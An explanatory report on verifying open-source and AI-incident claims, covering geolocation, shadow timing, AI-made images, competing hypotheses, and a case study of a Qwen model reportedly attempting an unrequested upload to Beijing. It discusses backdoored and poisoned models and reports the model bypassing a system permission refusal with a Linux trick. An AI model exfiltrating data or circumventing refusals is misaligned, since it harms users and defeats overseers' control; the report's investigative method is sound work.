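Open-source groups such as Bellingcat make their claims easier to check. Bellingcat publishes guides to its methods, and its articles typically show the original posts, the matching landmarks and the coordinates, so a reader who distrusts the group can repeat the match. Bellingcat has also worked with lawyers from the Global Legal Action Network to develop a stricter procedure for material that may go to court.

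### From upload to place and time

Suppose a user posts a video of smoke above a chemical plant and writes that the government is hiding an explosion that happened there that morning. An investigator saves the page and computes a hash before contacting the user, who might then delete the post.

The investigator next looks for earlier copies by running still frames from the video through image search engines. A copy older than the alleged explosion disproves the claim, as happened with the Yemeni video that people passed off as an explosion at Kirana Hills. Even if no older copy turns up, the earliest one found may not be the original, because people could have shared the video privately first. The Protocol therefore recommends the phrase "first copy found online". The investigator asks whoever posted that copy for the original file, since social media sites often remove metadata.

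To find where a video was filmed, the investigator compares the chimneys, roofs and roads in it with satellite images. If a chimney appears exactly in front of a water tower, the camera was somewhere on the line that runs through both. A second pair of aligned landmarks gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

Shadows can give the time of day. On flat ground,

tan(angle of the sun above the horizon) = height of an object / length of its shadow

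If a lamp post 6 metres tall casts an 8-metre shadow, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. At a latitude of 50 degrees north on the March equinox, the sun is at that angle about 84 minutes before and 84 minutes after its highest point. The shadow points west of north in the morning and east of north in the afternoon, so its direction shows which time is right. If the shadow could be anywhere from 7.5 to 8.5 metres long, the time from the sun's highest point could be between 55 and 105 minutes.

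The sun takes the same path across the sky at the March and September equinoxes, so an investigator cannot use shadows to tell a spring video from an autumn one. Leaves on the trees, weather records or a building that went up in the summer might settle the question. Even then, the investigator knows only where and when somebody filmed smoke. The smoke could have come from routine burning of waste gas, and the video contains no evidence about what the government knew.

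### Images that no camera took

The cover of the 2020 Berkeley Protocol is a fake satellite image made with AI. By 2026 anyone can produce a convincing image or short video from a written description, and visible mistakes such as misshapen hands no longer reliably expose a fake. Software for detecting AI-made images helps only a little. Like any screening test, it will raise mostly false alarms if few of the images are fake.

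Because image generators can alter photographs, matching the landmarks and shadows in an image to a place and time shows that the scene fits them, but not that a camera recorded the event. Someone could give a generator a real photograph of a chemical works and have it add an explosion. The chimneys and shadows would still be correct because they came from the photograph.

Investigators need evidence that a forger could not easily have made. A commercial satellite image taken later on the day of the reported event might show scorched roofs. Videos from unconnected people should show the same shape of smoke at the same moment, although one forger could now produce several angles. Some cameras attach a signed digital record of how they took a picture. This record is useful when present, but its absence means little because many cameras do not make one and websites often remove it.

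Convincing fakes also make it easier for a guilty party to dismiss a genuine video as AI-made. The original file and a witness willing to answer questions are the best protection against this.

### Competing hypotheses

ICD 203 requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives but does not prescribe a method. One well-known method is analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by Richards Heuer at the CIA. An analyst makes a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The preferred explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, which is often not the one with the most evidence for it. In the yellow rain affair, the refugees' vomiting and rashes fitted both a toxin attack and ordinary illness, so they would not count against either explanation.

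Experiments have not shown that the method reliably improves judgment. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues tested it on professionals analysing a complex case. It reduced their tendency to favour evidence for their first theory, but only among those without experience in intelligence. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who were trained in the method with colleagues who were not. The trained analysts judged the usefulness of information better, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts worked much better, cutting the average error by 61%.

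The method's plain count gives a serious contradiction the same weight as a trivial one, and it counts two copies of one report twice. It is safer to ask how much more likely each independent item would be under one explanation than under another. The table is still worth making because it requires an analyst to write down innocent explanations, but it cannot help if the true explanation is missing from it.

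### Evidence of an AI incident

Published advice on verifying AI incidents covers only parts of the problem. The Loss of Control Observatory's researchers suggest contacting people who post screenshots, and Bollinger and colleagues recommend looking for technical evidence separate from a company's own account. The right-hand column below is an inference from such advice and earlier disputes, not an established standard.

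| What an outsider might hold | How it can mislead | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript or screenshot | Someone edited it or left out the instructions behind the answer; the model invented a reason for its behaviour | A link to the conversation on the company's own site; the complete record; the same result from another user |
| Network log | Someone altered it; an address shows where traffic came from, but not who or what directed it | A matching log from the other end of the connection |
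| Open weights | A third party altered the copy; different software or settings changed the output | A hash that matches the developer's release; the same behaviour on another laboratory's computers |
| Leaked document | It is a forgery, an abandoned draft or one page of a longer file | The whole file; a second source who did not get it from the first; details that outsiders can check |

A genuine document can be the most misleading item in the table, as the control sample in the Skripal case showed. An entry in an incident database adds no evidence for a claim. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classifies a report on Chinese models as an incident even though, according to its machine-written explanation, some experts question the report's methodology.

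### Three explanations for the Qwen upload

Cohere's record of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next trying to upload a test string to Beijing has at least three possible explanations.

The first is a planted function, which somebody deliberately trained into the model to send data out. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malicious code hidden in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for. A planted function is a learned behaviour stored in the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. The original developer may not be responsible for it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how attackers can poison training data or saved copies of a model. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, so there are many copies to poison. A researcher writing for Origin looked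 for a state that supplied its AI companies with ready-made backdoors and found no public evidence of one. This is only weak evidence against a planted function, because any such scheme would be secret.

The second explanation is that the model picked up the habit while training in simulated workplaces. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said his company's own models had acquired strange habits this way. A separate test also suggests that the model generally tends to overstep. According to Constantin, it tried to create a disk in the computer's memory without the necessary permissions and, when the system refused, used a Linux trick to get around the refusal. The workaround had no apparent connection with Beijing.

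The third is a test error. Cohere's software might have mixed in text from another run, formatted the instructions wrongly or loaded a damaged copy of the model. Such an error could explain why the model's reasoning refers to a conversation that never took place.

#### What the replays can settle

The security company Check Point repeated part of the incident three days after Cohere's announcement. As described in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to just before the destination and let it finish the command 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model wrote 52 different destinations, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. A planted function should produce a working address that its maker controls, so the result is good evidence against a function that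 always sends data to one place from this point in the task.

In another replay, Check Point swapped two program names in an earlier command, which changed how often the model then used the network. Sensitivity to such a trivial detail fits a model completing a familiar pattern. This is weaker evidence than the scattered addresses, because a planted function might also depend on an exact trigger.

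As Wes points out, both replays start after the model has begun a command, so they cannot measure how often it would attempt an upload when given only the original task. They also start from Cohere's record, so they cannot reveal an error in the test that produced it.

Further tests could separate the explanations. The expectations below are inferences:

| Observation | Planted function | Training residue | Test error |
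|---|---|---|---|
| Other laboratories see unrequested uploads with the official weights | Expected, if they hit the trigger | Expected, but rarely | Not expected |
| Uploads occur only with Cohere's software or copy of the model | Possible, if someone altered the copy | Possible | Expected |
| Most attempts go to one working address under one owner's control | Expected | Possible, if training used that address | Not expected |
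| The model sends valuable files more often than worthless ones | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| The address appears in Alibaba's training simulations | Possible | Expected | Not expected |

For the first test, a laboratory would need to make about 300,000 fresh calls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, assuming attempts occur once in 100,000 calls, the upper limit Cohere gave. If the true rate is lower, it would need more.

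Laboratories must also test the model that the claim is about. Pangeanic notes that Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.8-Flash has built-in tools and other features that the downloadable Flash-Next lacks, so a clean result from the hosted service would be weak evidence against Cohere's claim. Many people run compressed copies, which can also behave differently. Comparing hashes would show whether Cohere and the other laboratories had used identical weights.

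On the public evidence, training residue is likely, a test error is unlikely and a planted function is very unlikely, as ICD 203 defines those terms. Confidence in this assessment is low because Cohere has published the record of only one unprompted attempt. The assessment is an inference, not an investigator's finding. An unrequested upload of real files to a working address would change this assessment sharply.

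### An order of action

No published standard gives a complete procedure for verifying a suspected AI incident. The order of the steps below is inferred from the Berkeley Protocol, ICD 203 and the cases in which accusers made mistakes.

An investigator should first split the claim into parts, as Wes does by separating whether an upload was started, where it was directed, whether data was transmitted and what the intent was. Cohere's record supports the claims about the upload's start and destination, shows that no data got out and does not settle the intent. An accusation that Alibaba hid the behaviour would be a further claim that needs its own evidence.

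The next step is to preserve the evidence before anyone contacts the accused. For an AI model, this means saving the output, weights, full instructions, software version and settings, and recording outside facts that might change. For example, a dated check on the day of Cohere's test might have shown whether the storage folder in Beijing existed then.

Other laboratories should then try to repeat the result from the beginning of the task, and run the same task on other companies' models as a baseline. They need the raw records, just as seismologists needed the original recordings of the 1997 tremor. Bot Mutiny reports that one early sceptic read the records Cohere eventually released and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. If Cohere had published the records with its announcement, journalists might have written more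 careful headlines from the start.

Before publication, the investigator should question the accused privately, as WHO normally does with outbreak rumours. The questions should have answers that outsiders can check. For example, an investigator could ask Alibaba who owned the storage folder, when it existed and whether any training simulation used it. A short deadline prevents the accused from delaying publication indefinitely. Investigators who rely on a leaker must take care that the questions do not identify that person. Cohere's test began on a Friday, according to *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), and the company announced the result on the Monday. Its post contained no response from Alibaba.

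The published report should give the likelihood of each part of the claim, use separate sentences to state confidence, and identify what evidence would change the conclusion. Any correction should appear in the same place as the original claim and explain what was wrong. Deleting an article, as The Sun did with its story on the Wuhan pollution map, does not tell readers why the claim was false.

### Urgent warnings

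Such careful verification takes time, and a warning about an AI agent spreading between computers may be useless a week later. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) similarly objects that a formal chain of custody is reasonable to demand of a war crimes investigator but not of a reporter on deadline. ICD 203 itself requires analysis to arrive in time for someone to act on it.

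Saving a page and computing a hash take minutes, so a deadline is no reason to skip them. Repeating a test and waiting for the accused to answer take longer, so some kinds of warning can go out before these steps are done.

Investigators can issue graded alerts, which become more specific as the evidence improves. A single well-preserved record is enough to privately warn the people at risk, describe the behaviour and suggest a precaution. Independent repetition would justify a public statement that the behaviour is real. Naming who caused it requires evidence linking them to it, and an accusation of intent or concealment usually requires documents or witnesses from inside. Similarly, Wes says that companies using Qwen do not need the same evidence to restrict what the model may do as to replace it, and he recommends withholding broad authority from it while the investigation continues.

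Readers may ignore the grade, as they ignored the "unverified" label on the Tel Aviv earthquake alert. The first sentence of an early alert should therefore be accurate even when quoted alone. "Block unapproved uploads by AI agents" meets that test and accuses nobody. If users need to know which model is involved to protect themselves, the alert can name the model and the observed behaviour, and leave out the developer's motives until there is evidence about them.
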